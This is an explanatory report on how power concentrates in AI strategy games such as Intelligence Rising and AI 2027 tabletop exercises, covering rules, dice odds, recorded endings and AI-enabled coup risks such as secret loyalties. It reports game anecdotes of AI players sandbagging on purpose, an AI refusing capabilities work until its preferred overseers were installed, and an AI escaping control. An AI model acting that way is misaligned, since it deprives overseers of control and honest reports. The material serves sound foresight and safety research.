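# Who ends up in control: power concentration in AI strategy games and tabletop exercises

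## What are AI strategy games, and what counts as concentrated power in one?

AI strategy games are role-playing exercises about the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. Players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, choose what those leaders do as the technology advances, and deal with the consequences for the rest of the game. Most of these games are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based simulations run by a facilitator who decides the effects of each action.

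Billy Perrigo's TIME article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a Paris session of a game called Intelligence Rising. The twelve players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Their teams were racing towards artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do almost any task better and more cheaply than a person. An hour in, when it was still 2026 in the game, the team playing the United States decided to block all chip exports to China to slow a rival down. The facilitator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip plants. That endangered everybody at the table, and the other teams had to respond.

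### How a tabletop exercise works

Organisers first assign roles. In Intelligence Rising, each role is a whole institution, such as the US government or Alphabet, played by two or three people. The exercises that follow the AI 2027 forecast, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of that year, also include roles for individuals. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one of these exercises in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He played the AI, others played a US president and a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. The choice of roles affects what a game can reveal about power. If the smallest actor on the American side is "the US government", players can easily show the United States winning, but they will have more trouble showing a president taking power away from Congress.

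Play then runs in rounds. At Adler's table, thirty minutes of play represented a few months. In each round, players bargain, threaten and make promises, then commit to actions, some publicly and some privately through the facilitator. Private actions let players cheat. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Microsoft team that signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing it. Players behaved roughly this way in most of the paper's games.

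Someone has to decide what the players' actions lead to, which game designers call adjudication. In large wargames, a separate group called the white cell often does this so that players will trust the rulings. In a tabletop exercise, one facilitator can usually do it alone, using judgement, rules or dice. The rulings depend on assumptions. For example, when an American team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalise a company (take full control of it for the state), the facilitator may require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. This may well be realistic, but it also makes one route to concentrated power harder for Americans.

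Dice decide some of the things that nobody at the table could know. In Adler's game they set the AI's values, and a bad roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In Intelligence Rising, a roll typically decides whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe, even if the players have all agreed to slow down and kept to it.

Players can explain their actions in the debrief after the last round, and an observer who leaves before then may misjudge what an AI was doing with its power. A commenter under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* passes on a story about one exercise in which the AI on the Western side had good intentions, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western governments tried to draw more ability out of the AI, its player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.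 The other Western players were horrified because they assumed that they had a misaligned AI, one that pursued goals its developers never intended. The AI's player explained only after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with such AI.

### Where the method comes from, and what it is for

Militaries have long used wargames to train officers and to explore conflicts they hoped to avoid. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples include short British "decision games" from the Second World War, in which people answer questions about a prompt, and games about nuclear catastrophes from the 1960s. Full-scale wargames can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall between decision games and full-scale wargames. A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its designers have struggled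 to make it much shorter.

Policy staff use similar methods, and some senior officials have applied them to AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process across several departments for the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. Officials met in the White House Situation Room, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race, and played those moves against each other. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the best-documented civilian game, Intelligence Rising, after a 2017 visit to Oxford, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page.

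Organisers run these games to explore choices, to teach, or to test plans, and the purpose affects what they record. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, but players can attempt almost anything, so they sometimes find possibilities that its designers had not considered. Other organisers are more interested in whether a strategy works against opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for handling AI fail once someone examines them closely and games them out. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement tested their own plans this way in Warsaw in September 2025. *AGI animals wargame* reports that great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode their campaigns.

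Games can show which options people reach for under pressure and who tries to stop them, but they don't forecast what will happen. The people behind Intelligence Rising expect very powerful AI within a few years and think it likely to be dangerous, and they have built that view into the rules. They admit that the game is a flawed tool for prediction. In Paris, no team spent anything on safety research in the round when human-level AI came within reach. The facilitator told them that on those terms catastrophe was only a matter of time, and it did happen. If nine games in ten ended that way, the figure would describe these players under these rules, not a 90% chance of the same thing happening in the world.

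### Who holds control when the game ends

A game ends with concentrated power if, when play stops, a single person, small group, company, state or bloc (a government and its allied companies acting together) can override everyone else. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described extreme power concentration to Zershaaneh Qureshi as a small group gaining de facto control over global political and economic decisions. A group can have that control even while a president and a parliament stay in office.

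Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025) tells a story of this kind. It is a written scenario that nobody played as a game, but it clearly illustrates one-person rule. Most of the other examples below come from Intelligence Rising. The highest level of technology in that game is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which has effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution.

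| Control lies with | Example | Concentrated ending? |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group | A chief executive makes his company's AIs secretly loyal to him and rules from behind the US presidency, in the AI Futures Project story | Yes |
| One company | Tencent deploys RTAI from a secret project, the result that American hackers try to prevent in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Yes, if Tencent can then override China's government too |
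| One state or bloc | China nationalises Baidu and uses the resulting lead in cyber operations to disable every rival | Yes |
| Several rivals | Two or more teams deploy safe RTAI on the final turn | No |
| An AI system | The AI in the Paris game escapes human control and wipes out humanity | No person or institution holds control |
| Nobody | A nuclear war leaves no government or company able to direct events | No |

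The examples for one company, one state and nobody are extrapolated from moves that players have made, and no published account describes a game's ending in exactly those words. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games of Intelligence Rising. Some games also ended before anyone had RTAI because one side had gained a decisive advantage, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this was infrequent.

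The categories describe who ends up in control, not whether the ending is good. In the more hopeful of the two endings of AI 2027, the US government partly nationalises AI development and a small oversight committee ends up in charge. Humanity avoids an AI takeover, but power is still concentrated. The AI Futures Project itself regards giving one committee that much power as a less than desirable part of the story. Kastner's chief executive presides over peace and prosperity.

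Human rule and AI rule can be hard to tell apart. Kastner points out that an executive who seizes power with loyal AI looks the same from outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. In a game, unlike in real life, the person playing the AI knows its goals, which are set by a dice roll or the facilitator. An ending with several rivals can also be unstable. When more than one team in Intelligence Rising deploys RTAI, each team rolls separately for safety, and one bad roll ruins the ending for all of them.

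### Gathering power and keeping it

A centralising move is an action during play that brings AI systems, computing power, force or authority under fewer decision-makers. Examples include nationalising a company and merging two AI projects. Such moves make a concentrated ending more likely, but a game can have either without the other.

Another commenter under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* was at an AI 2027 game in which the Trump administration and its allies took over the leading American AI company, which nominally gave them a lot of power. The company's AI then refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until the labs put people it trusted in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. The takeover had not given the administration control, because it could not make the company's most important worker, the AI, do that work.

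In the reverse case, two governments leave their AI companies alone, and one American company reaches RTAI through ordinary research well ahead of everyone else. Its AI proves safe and powerful enough to override any state. That company ends up in control even though nobody seized or merged anything during play. A record that listed only dramatic seizures of power would miss this game. Hadshar has a similar worry about the real world, and points to gradual processes as well as deliberate power grabs.

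### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme centralising move within a country is a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar call it an AI-enabled coup when a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI that does their jobs would remove that check.

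They name three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalties:** AI systems replace soldiers, officials or company staff and obey one leader, who no longer needs human supporters.
- **Secret loyalties:** AI systems appear to serve the law or the public while they advance one person's hidden agenda, and they can pass the same loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
- **Exclusive access:** A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

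Each of the three shows up differently in a game. Singular loyalty is at stake when a president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and says nothing about illegal orders. Secret loyalty will probably come up as a private action that a company head submits to the facilitator, and the other players may learn of it only in the debrief. Exclusive access is easy to mistake for prudence, because a company can cite legitimate security reasons for withholding its best model from everyone else. It also increases the other two dangers, since a leader with superhuman advice is better able to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

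Members of the AI Futures Project gave widely varying guesses, from 2% to 20%, for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator if AI itself does not take over. Kastner's story depends on several conditions that favor the executive, including one company having a commanding lead and AI's goals being easier to set than to check.

Even a successful coup may not produce a concentrated ending, because it captures only one state. If a rival state has AI of similar strength, the game still ends with several rivals, one of them now a dictatorship. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that coup leaders in the country at the forefront of AI could eventually control the rest of the world, but this depends on very rapid progress giving that country extreme dominance. The new ruler may also soon lose power if the AI that carried out the coup was misaligned all along.

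### Three bodies of evidence

The largest record of these games covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024, whose three facilitators pooled their recollections in a paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A second set of evidence comes from the exercises around *AI 2027*, about 25 of which informed the forecast, and from players' accounts of individual runs. The third set covers several smaller games and the Day After AGI exercises of RAND, an American research organisation, which simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. One of the smaller games is The Endgame, a role-play for about 40 people that a game designer describes in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*.

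No organiser is known to have published a full count of how its games ended. In many places, this report therefore relies on a facilitator's estimate, such as "often", instead of a percentage, and the only record of a game may be one player's account.

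## How is Intelligence Rising played, and what record do its games leave?

Intelligence Rising grew out of an exercise with almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator worked out the results from what he knew about AI and world politics. Shahar Avin took part in a three-person role-play in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. He developed the exercise over the next two years with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, now at Wichita State University.

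Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox count more than 30 of these early events, with between 3 and 70 participants, in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). They wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the real actor had only a 10% chance of doing. In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and a working artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fictional sources were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

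The games allowed so much freedom that no two were alike, and the designers had trouble finding patterns. In late summer 2019 they developed a structured tabletop game at a five-day workshop in Oxford. Its four teams were the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

The game has few teams partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had tried others in the free-form games. They found that actors with no advanced AI research of their own, and no authority over anyone else's, had few moves and seldom changed the outcome. That may be true of the world, but leaving these actors out means that every player starts out powerful. A startup appears only as a shock that the facilitator introduces, so players never see one grow from nothing and beat them all.

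Because of the pandemic, the designers began testing an online version in April 2020, using Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. This version introduced formal conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players following the online materials on laptops and phones. The core rules stayed much the same until 2023, when the designers added a "Policy Tree" based on new research on governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the Policy Tree out of their paper.

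Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, now owns Intelligence Rising. It took over operations in 2022 and had received the intellectual property from the nine original collaborators by April 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024).

### What a team has to work with

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players, briefly explains the four scores each team has. Hard power is military force. Soft power covers most other kinds of influence, such as shaping public opinion, passing laws and attracting researchers. A team uses cyber power to hack its rivals or keep them out. The fourth score is budget, which a team can use to buy more of the other three.

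Teams also have a resource called AI talent, which they spend on research. It represents data and compute as well as researchers. Compute became so contentious during play that the designers eventually built a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

Talent lets a team move up the technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels, and research at level 4 opens the way to RTAI. RTAI can be either AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

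Teams gain resources from the advances they make during the game. In the slides' examples, a general language model adds a point of talent, a text-completion product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. A team that does well in research can therefore do more research next turn and has more force or influence to protect it, so the leader's advantage tends to grow unless somebody interferes.

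All the teams share one more score, global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. Many AI products create "concerns", such as job losses or disinformation, which lower stability if nobody deals with them. Hostile acts between the United States and China also lower it.

### Winning and losing

The slides give two ways for a team to win and two ways for everyone to lose. These outcomes do not correspond exactly to who ends up in control.

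| Result | Condition | Is one side in control? |
|---|---|---|
| A team wins | One of its four scores is 3 points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn | Probably, if the lead is in hard or cyber power; less clearly if it is in soft power or budget |
| A team wins | It safely develops AGI or CAIS | Probably, unless a rival does so as well |
| Everyone loses | Global stability reaches 0 | Not necessarily; order has broken down |
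| Everyone loses | A team develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety measures | No person or institution can count on being in control |

The first condition rewards players for building up a crushing lead over everyone else, whether or not they would want to live under such a government or company. The slides describe no shared victory. Several teams can each deploy safe RTAI, but a team that only helps keep the peace meets neither condition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that players tend to treat one side's gain as another's loss even though no rule requires it.

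### How a turn works

A round takes about half an hour and represents two years. With four to six rounds, a game usually covers about a decade. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, partly so that the world's politics would still be recognisable at the end. They later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate.

1. **Negotiation.** Teams talk to one another, openly or in private, and make whatever deals they like.
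2. **Policy actions.** Each team commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Players can propose anything, from a treaty to a blockade. At least one of the two must be public, and the other can be a secret between the team and the facilitator.
3. **Research.** Each team assigns all its talent to projects on the technology tree. It can hide this from the other teams as well.
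4. **Resolution.** The facilitator resolves all the actions together, rolling several six-sided dice where the result is in doubt. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success.
5. **News.** The facilitator describes how the world has changed, updates the scores and leaves out anything that happened in secret.

Because teams are limited to two actions, a US team that uses one to help its president win re-election has only one left for everything else. Elections come every second turn, and a dice roll decides them, adjusted for circumstances such as the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. If the president loses, the same players continue as a successor who may have quite different goals, whereas China's team faces nothing equivalent.

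Late in a game, teams may agree to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. The facilitator may then ask each party in secret whether it is complying or defecting. Cheating is harder if the parties have put effort into verification. When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, the facilitator usually asks whether it would rather wait. If it goes ahead, the safety research on the technology tree counts towards the safety roll. The three facilitators did not all handle this roll the same way, and they sometimes disagreed on how to treat an attempt to nationalise a company.

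### An invented turn: the government comes for Alphabet

The following turn is fictional. It follows the sequence above, but the scores, the number of dice and the events are made up.

In turn four, Alphabet has more talent than anyone else and is close to RTAI. The US government wants the final say over when Alphabet releases its next system. Alphabet's players offer a public-private partnership in which the company keeps the final say, and the government's players turn it down.

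The teams now write down their actions. The government publicly moves to nationalise Alphabet and secretly searches Tencent's networks for hidden research. Alphabet's players suspect something is coming but do not know what. They use their public action to campaign for the company's image as a responsible developer, and their secret action to hire. They put five of their six talent points into advancing the technology and one into safety. China publicly offers jobs to any researcher who wants to leave Alphabet and secretly tries to steal the company's work.

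The facilitator resolves the takeover first. If China had moved against Tencent, he might simply have allowed it. In the American case, he asks for an opposed soft power check to represent Alphabet's legal challenge. The government has 5 points of soft power and rolls five dice, while Alphabet has 4 and rolls four. The government wins only if it rolls more successes than Alphabet, which gives it about a 45% chance. If the facilitator also asked for a roll to represent Congress, say at least one success on two dice, the chance of passing both would drop to about 25%.

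The government rolls two successes and Alphabet rolls one, so the takeover goes through. The facilitator then decides what the government has gained. He rules that a third of Alphabet's talent resigns and that the company's players will now choose their research jointly with the government. Global stability drops by a point. He then tells the Chinese team, but not the Americans, that the Chinese theft succeeded.

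Turn four also brings an election, and with unemployment high and the takeover unpopular, the president loses. The leading AI company has passed from its executives to one president and then to another in half an hour. No side is in control yet, because China has a copy of the research that everyone was fighting over.

### Who played the 43 games

The 43 games took almost 200 hours in all. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. These figures add up to more than 43 because some games had two or three facilitators.

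Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often concerned about AI risk. These had 20 to 60 participants, who did not know one another beforehand. The other 38 were for existing groups of 4 to 20 people, usually 8 to 12.

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or non-governmental organisation | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Training course outside a university | 6 |
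| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |
| Effective altruism conference | 5 |

The table has no separate row for governments. Some officials may well have played, since Technology Strategy Roleplay lists government AI policy teams among its clients, but we can't use the record to compare how officials and students behave. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, and seven across Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. Another eight were fully remote. None of the listed games was hosted in China, although every game had someone playing the Chinese government.

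The players knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. A further 14 games had at least a couple of such people. Their background makes the technical and political moves more plausible, but it also means many players were already worried about the dangers the game is meant to teach.

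Roughly half of the games were paid for. The appendix to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper lists 22 paid games out of 43. One of those was at a conference rather than for an existing group, so 21 of the 38 games for existing groups were paid and 17 were free. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that 22 of the 38 were paid and 17 were free, which adds up to 39.

### How three facilitators remembered them

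The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. The form had questions about who had played, whether the rules had been changed, and how prominent each of eleven themes had been, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent. It also had space to describe the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators completed 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. They had also written reports for clients on about a quarter of the games.

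Alexander Saeri, the paper's only author who had not facilitated games, then ran an exercise to draw out what the other three had learned. They agreed on three questions: which insights policymakers needed to hear, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder, and each then listed their answers separately.

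Finally, the four facilitators met around an online whiteboard. They sorted their answers into clusters, named the clusters and added further observations as they talked. For the question about recurring behaviour, they ended up with 12 clusters, including "Races are destabilising" and "Division into blocs by state lines". The published table pairs the trends in each cluster with an example of what players might do.

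Because the facilitators wrote their lists separately, each could recall things the others had not. But their memories were not independent, because they had compared notes for years to improve the game. For the 26 games without a form, they had to rely on memory unless there was a client report. The method is good at identifying things that happened repeatedly, but much less suited to establishing whether something happened in 12 games or in 20.

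### Games outside the record

The paper's list of 43 games leaves out some Intelligence Rising games played from 2020 to 2024. Technology Strategy Roleplay counted about 50 by April 2024, including more than 20 since November 2022, a period for which the paper lists only 14. Games with the Policy Tree probably account for part of the gap. Games led by newer facilitators may also account for some of it, since the charity had been training several.

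The charity was also running a separate series of three "high-stakes" games with an AI consultancy, meant to bring together people from industry, government and civil society. Two had taken place by April 2024, and the third was due that July. The charity had also passed £150,000 to a film company for a documentary based on its approach. *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, by the film's makers, probably describes this documentary. The film it describes is also called Intelligence Rising, and shows senior technologists, military strategists and policymakers playing through an AI crisis. Such a game could help show whether people with real authority use power differently from students.

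Organisers have continued to run the game since the record closed. Axios reported that by March 2025 companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could replace the original ones, and that there was a shortened version of about three hours. The Paris session that TIME reported is not among the 43 either, since the only French game on the list was for an insurance company in December 2020. These accounts add detail about particular games, but nobody has combined them with the older record into a single dataset.

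### The missing list of endings

The paper's appendix lists the date, facilitator, client type and location of each of the 43 games, and whether the client paid, but not the result. There is no coded list of endings, which would usually have one row per game and use the same categories for each: which teams deployed RTAI, whether it was safe, who had a decisive lead, and whether anyone could still resist the winner.

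The 17 forms describe how each game ended, so someone with access to them could probably code those games fairly quickly. The list would still be partial, because facilitators chose whether to fill in the form, and they may have been more likely to do so after a memorable game.

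## How often did one side end up in control in Intelligence Rising?

Nobody has published a count of how many games left one company, state or bloc in control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the endings of their 43 games with words such as "often" and "not frequent", which support only a rough picture. More than one team often reached RTAI on the final turn, which left several rivals holding it at once. Now and then one side won earlier by building an overwhelming lead in cyber power. The facilitators also discuss games in which a single RTAI system became dominant, but they do not say how common these were.

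Other accounts of the game do not show how often one side ended up in control either. Technology Strategy Roleplay estimates that about 150 people from 11 clients played between November 2022 and April 2024, but its annual report does not cover how their games ended. CSER mentions surveys before and after play, observation during the game and facilitator assessments, but the planned publications from this work mostly concern what players learned.

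| What happened | How often, in the facilitators' words | Who held control |
|---|---|---|
| More than one team reached RTAI on the final turn | "often" | Several rivals, if every system was safe |
| One side gained a decisive cyber advantage before anyone had RTAI | "not frequent" | The side with the advantage |
| One RTAI system became dominant | No frequency given | Whoever commanded that system, if it was safe |
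| Teams agreed to slow down or to build RTAI jointly | "few games", with defections "common" | The parties together, if the agreement held |
| Conflict or some other shock upset the endgame | "unfortunately common" | Depends on what followed |
| A team used nuclear weapons | "a few games" | Not stated; possibly nobody |

The last column is an inference from the rules, because the facilitators did not sort endings by who held control. The frequencies can't be added up, because a single game could include a broken agreement, a cyber attack and two teams reaching RTAI.

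"Often" is hard to turn into a number because the facilitators don't say whether it refers to all the games or only to those that reached RTAI. They also don't say how many games ended with everyone losing because global stability reached zero, though in one of their examples it had dropped to 2 or 3 by turn four.

### Several winners at once

The facilitators call the most common pattern "Winners take all rather than winner takes all". In many of these games, two or more teams deployed RTAI on the same turn, instead of one team finishing first and taking everything. The facilitators call this result multipolar, meaning that there was more than one centre of power.

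Public research was one reason teams tied after competing for a decade. When a team published a breakthrough, its competitors put their own talent into the next step. The facilitator could also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery that everyone could use. When that happened, the tie came partly from the facilitator's decision.

Theft had a similar effect. Late in the game, one bloc was surprisingly often ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could then steal AI advances it had failed to make itself, sometimes even when companies and governments on the other side had pooled their defences. If the theft succeeded while the facilitator was resolving the final turn, the original leader had little time to respond. Sometimes neither side did anything about the theft, and both went on to roll for safety.

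Hardly any team dropped out of the AI race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that imminent safety concerns never persuaded a team to accept the facilitator's offer to wait. Similarly, Avin and colleagues found that players in almost all of the earliest structured games kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even if its value was unclear or earlier advances had proved dangerous.

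One reason not to read "often" as evidence that power would be evenly shared is that each turn covers two years. Two teams that deploy on the same turn could be more than a year apart on the game's calendar, so a narrow win looks the same as a tie. In reality, a year might be enough for the leader to shut everyone else out, especially if its AI was speeding up its own research.

Different teams could also be on the same side. China's government and Tencent usually acted as one, so if only those two teams reached RTAI, a single bloc would have all of it. The same would be true of two American companies working with Washington. The facilitators do not say how many ties were between opposing blocs.

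Finally, the game usually stops soon after RTAI appears. Players learn that several teams have it but don't play out what those teams then do to one another. The changes RTAI brings could be practically irreversible, according to CSER, so the years just after its arrival would matter a great deal for who ends up in control.

### Why the safety roll counts against shared control

One failed safety roll means a bad ending for everyone, so the chance of a good ending falls as the number of RTAI systems rises. If each system is safe with probability *p* and the rolls are independent, the probability that all *n* systems are safe is *pⁿ*.

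Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe. This number is only an illustration, since the real odds depended on the teams' safety research and on how the facilitator handled the roll. Two systems would both be safe 49% of the time, three would all be safe 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and four only 24% of the time. For three systems to have a 70% chance of all being safe, each would need about an 89% chance.

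This rule makes shared control look dangerous. A player who understands it has a good reason to want only one project to reach RTAI, even if it belongs to a rival. No published rule calls for a similar roll on whether the winner will treat everyone else decently, so players have to imagine the danger of having one ruler or hear about it in the facilitator's closing story.

The rule is reasonable if one runaway system could do worldwide damage whatever the others did. But it leaves out the possibility that two safe systems could contain an unsafe one. It also treats the systems as independent. Teams that relied on the same safety research would probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, three systems would be as safe as one.

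The odds also depend heavily on how much safety work the teams do before they roll. If three teams shared their safety work and raised each system's chance of being safe to 90%, all three would be safe 73% of the time, slightly better than a single project at 70%. If racing led them to cut corners and each chance fell to 50%, the figure would be 12.5%. Companies in the games usually behaved more like the second group. They put most of their talent into reaching RTAI, then hurried to add the missing safety technologies just before deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought coordination on safety research was critical, even if some companies and states took advantage of others' work.

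When several teams reached RTAI, they did not necessarily end up sharing control of the world. If three systems each had a 70% chance of being safe, about two in three such games would include at least one unsafe system, and the facilitators say only that these endings did "not go well". Rivals therefore shared control at the end of fewer games than they reached RTAI together, but nobody has reported how many fewer.

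### Winning through cyber power

Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a side can win without RTAI by keeping a 3-point lead in any score. Of these scores, Gruetzemacher and colleagues link only cyber power to games that ended early because one side had gained a decisive advantage.

Cyber power has some advantages over an army for a team that wants to take control. Teams can often build it through private actions, whereas building hard power is always public. Many players also seemed to feel that a cyber attack broke fewer norms than a military one. Research helps too, because the technology tree includes automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and autonomous cyber weapons. A team could therefore get far ahead before its rivals were alarmed. But it must hold the lead for a full turn, which gives its rivals one last chance to catch up if they notice.

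Early victories of this kind were infrequent, perhaps because teams were more tempted to use their hackers to steal AI research. Cyber power was most often decisive when used this way. The leader keeps its research after a theft, so theft tends to produce two contenders. A team's cyber power score therefore often helped to divide control between two sides instead of putting one side in control.

One online game ended with a single state in control, according to a later account by its facilitator and players. The Chinese team built a large cyber advantage while the Americans organised an international agreement to halt AI capabilities research. Alphabet broke the agreement and tried to develop AGI. China attacked the company, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and the Chinese-led coalition kept its cyber lead. With no serious rival left, China could spend years checking its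 safety procedures before it deployed CAIS. The roll succeeded, and China used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

That game shows that the categories overlap. China had a decisive cyber advantage and then also had the only RTAI, so a coder could count the game under either one. Coders would still agree on who held control.

### When China or the United States "won"

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many times China or the United States came first in the race, but they describe what tended to happen. They put "wins" in quotation marks when they write about a state coming first.

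When China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and both governments as more responsible than the AI companies. China's government and companies also found it easier to coordinate, sometimes because the state had nationalised a company. But the rules partly explain the connection between winning and safety. A team that develops RTAI wins only if the system is safe, so careful teams of any nationality should win more often.

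The players' portrayal of China is also weak evidence about the real China, because most players came from Europe and North America and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders. The facilitators noticed this but were not sure that the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

An American win did not always put the American government in control. The government often entered a partnership with a company in which the company kept the final decision on deploying RTAI and the government kept the armed forces that protected it. If both governments stayed out of AI development, American and other Western companies were more likely than Chinese ones to reach RTAI first. An American win could therefore leave Alphabet in control of the AI and the president in control of the army. Whether either could override the other would depend on what the AI could do, and the game usually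 ended before that became clear.

The AI spread the values of whichever side won. The facilitators describe these values as very much Chinese when China won and very much Western when the United States won. The prospect of living permanently under an opponent's values also led some states that were behind to start a conflict, even when the side in the lead had done excellent safety work.

The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values. But over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, particularly if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They considered this outcome far better than a global catastrophe. They also came to see an agreement protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success in games where one RTAI system became dominant.

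Such an agreement would make a big difference to who is in control, but only if the winner could not break it. The facilitators imagine China promising to let Western states develop their own RTAI, then developing it first. If China can change its mind, it can still override everyone, and Western autonomy lasts only as long as China allows it. To prevent this, developers would have to build technical safeguards into the AI, and outsiders would have to check that they had done so. States have never cooperated that closely on their most sensitive security technology.

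Even if the winner kept its promises, others might have little autonomy. The winner might decide that the drawbacks of letting others build RTAI were too great and offer them the use of its own system instead. Western states might then depend on a Chinese AI that would not do some of the things they wanted, and China would have the same problem if the Americans built RTAI first.

### Could one company "capture the future"?

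Players often objected to the idea that a single company could become rich enough to gain a strategic advantage over everyone and "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have had a realistic view of how markets work, or may have struggled to imagine a plausible outcome very unlike anything they had experienced. The facilitators mention the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent that people might be overlooking.

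The comparison with the East India Company supports part of the scenario. The company was a trading business that came to govern large parts of India with its own army, which shows that a company can rule people who never chose it. But it operated under a British charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, so it is a poor example of a company overriding its own state. An AI company would have to do that to be fully in control.

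Events in the games make the idea more plausible than history does. In the games, American technology companies often grew until their research capacity and ready cash matched or exceeded what the government could put into AI. The facilitators also see real-world forces that favor whoever is ahead. Talented researchers want to work with each other, and few companies can afford the compute that the most advanced models need. But the facilitators also point out that DeepMind had an exceptional concentration of talent in 2019 and still faced serious competitors later, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

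The rules allow a company to win this way if it holds a lasting 3-point lead in budget, even if it has no RTAI and no weapons. The facilitators do not say whether any company ever did. Players who think the idea is absurd may never try it, and a facilitator who has just heard all the players object may be reluctant to rule that it has happened. Either reaction would make single-company endings rarer in play than one would expect from the rules alone.

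## Which moves gathered control into fewer hands in Intelligence Rising?

Control usually shifted in small steps. Players spent the first turns hiring researchers and spying on each other, then formed national blocs, and tried partnerships or nationalisation near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of these moves in their table of recurring behaviour, which rarely shows how often each one occurred.

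### Hoarding talent and chips

Players focused heavily on AI talent, and each team had its own ways of getting more. In the table's examples, Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, the US government gives more visas to AI researchers, and Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games. China's investment in chip factories counts as the same kind of move because talent includes compute, the hardware and time needed to train and run AI.

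A team that already had talent found it easier to get more. In the version of the game that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolled one die for each point of talent it put into a project. If one success is enough and a 5 or a 6 counts, as in the later rules, a team with two points succeeds 56% of the time and a team with four succeeds 80%. Companies prioritized projects that raised their research capacity, so a success often gave them more dice on the next turn. Poaching worked better than recruiting graduates because it also took a die away from another team.

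The rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* also reward hoarding, because a lasting lead in any one score wins the game. Governments often built up their scores for that reason, so the games can't show how much people in these positions would hoard without that reward.

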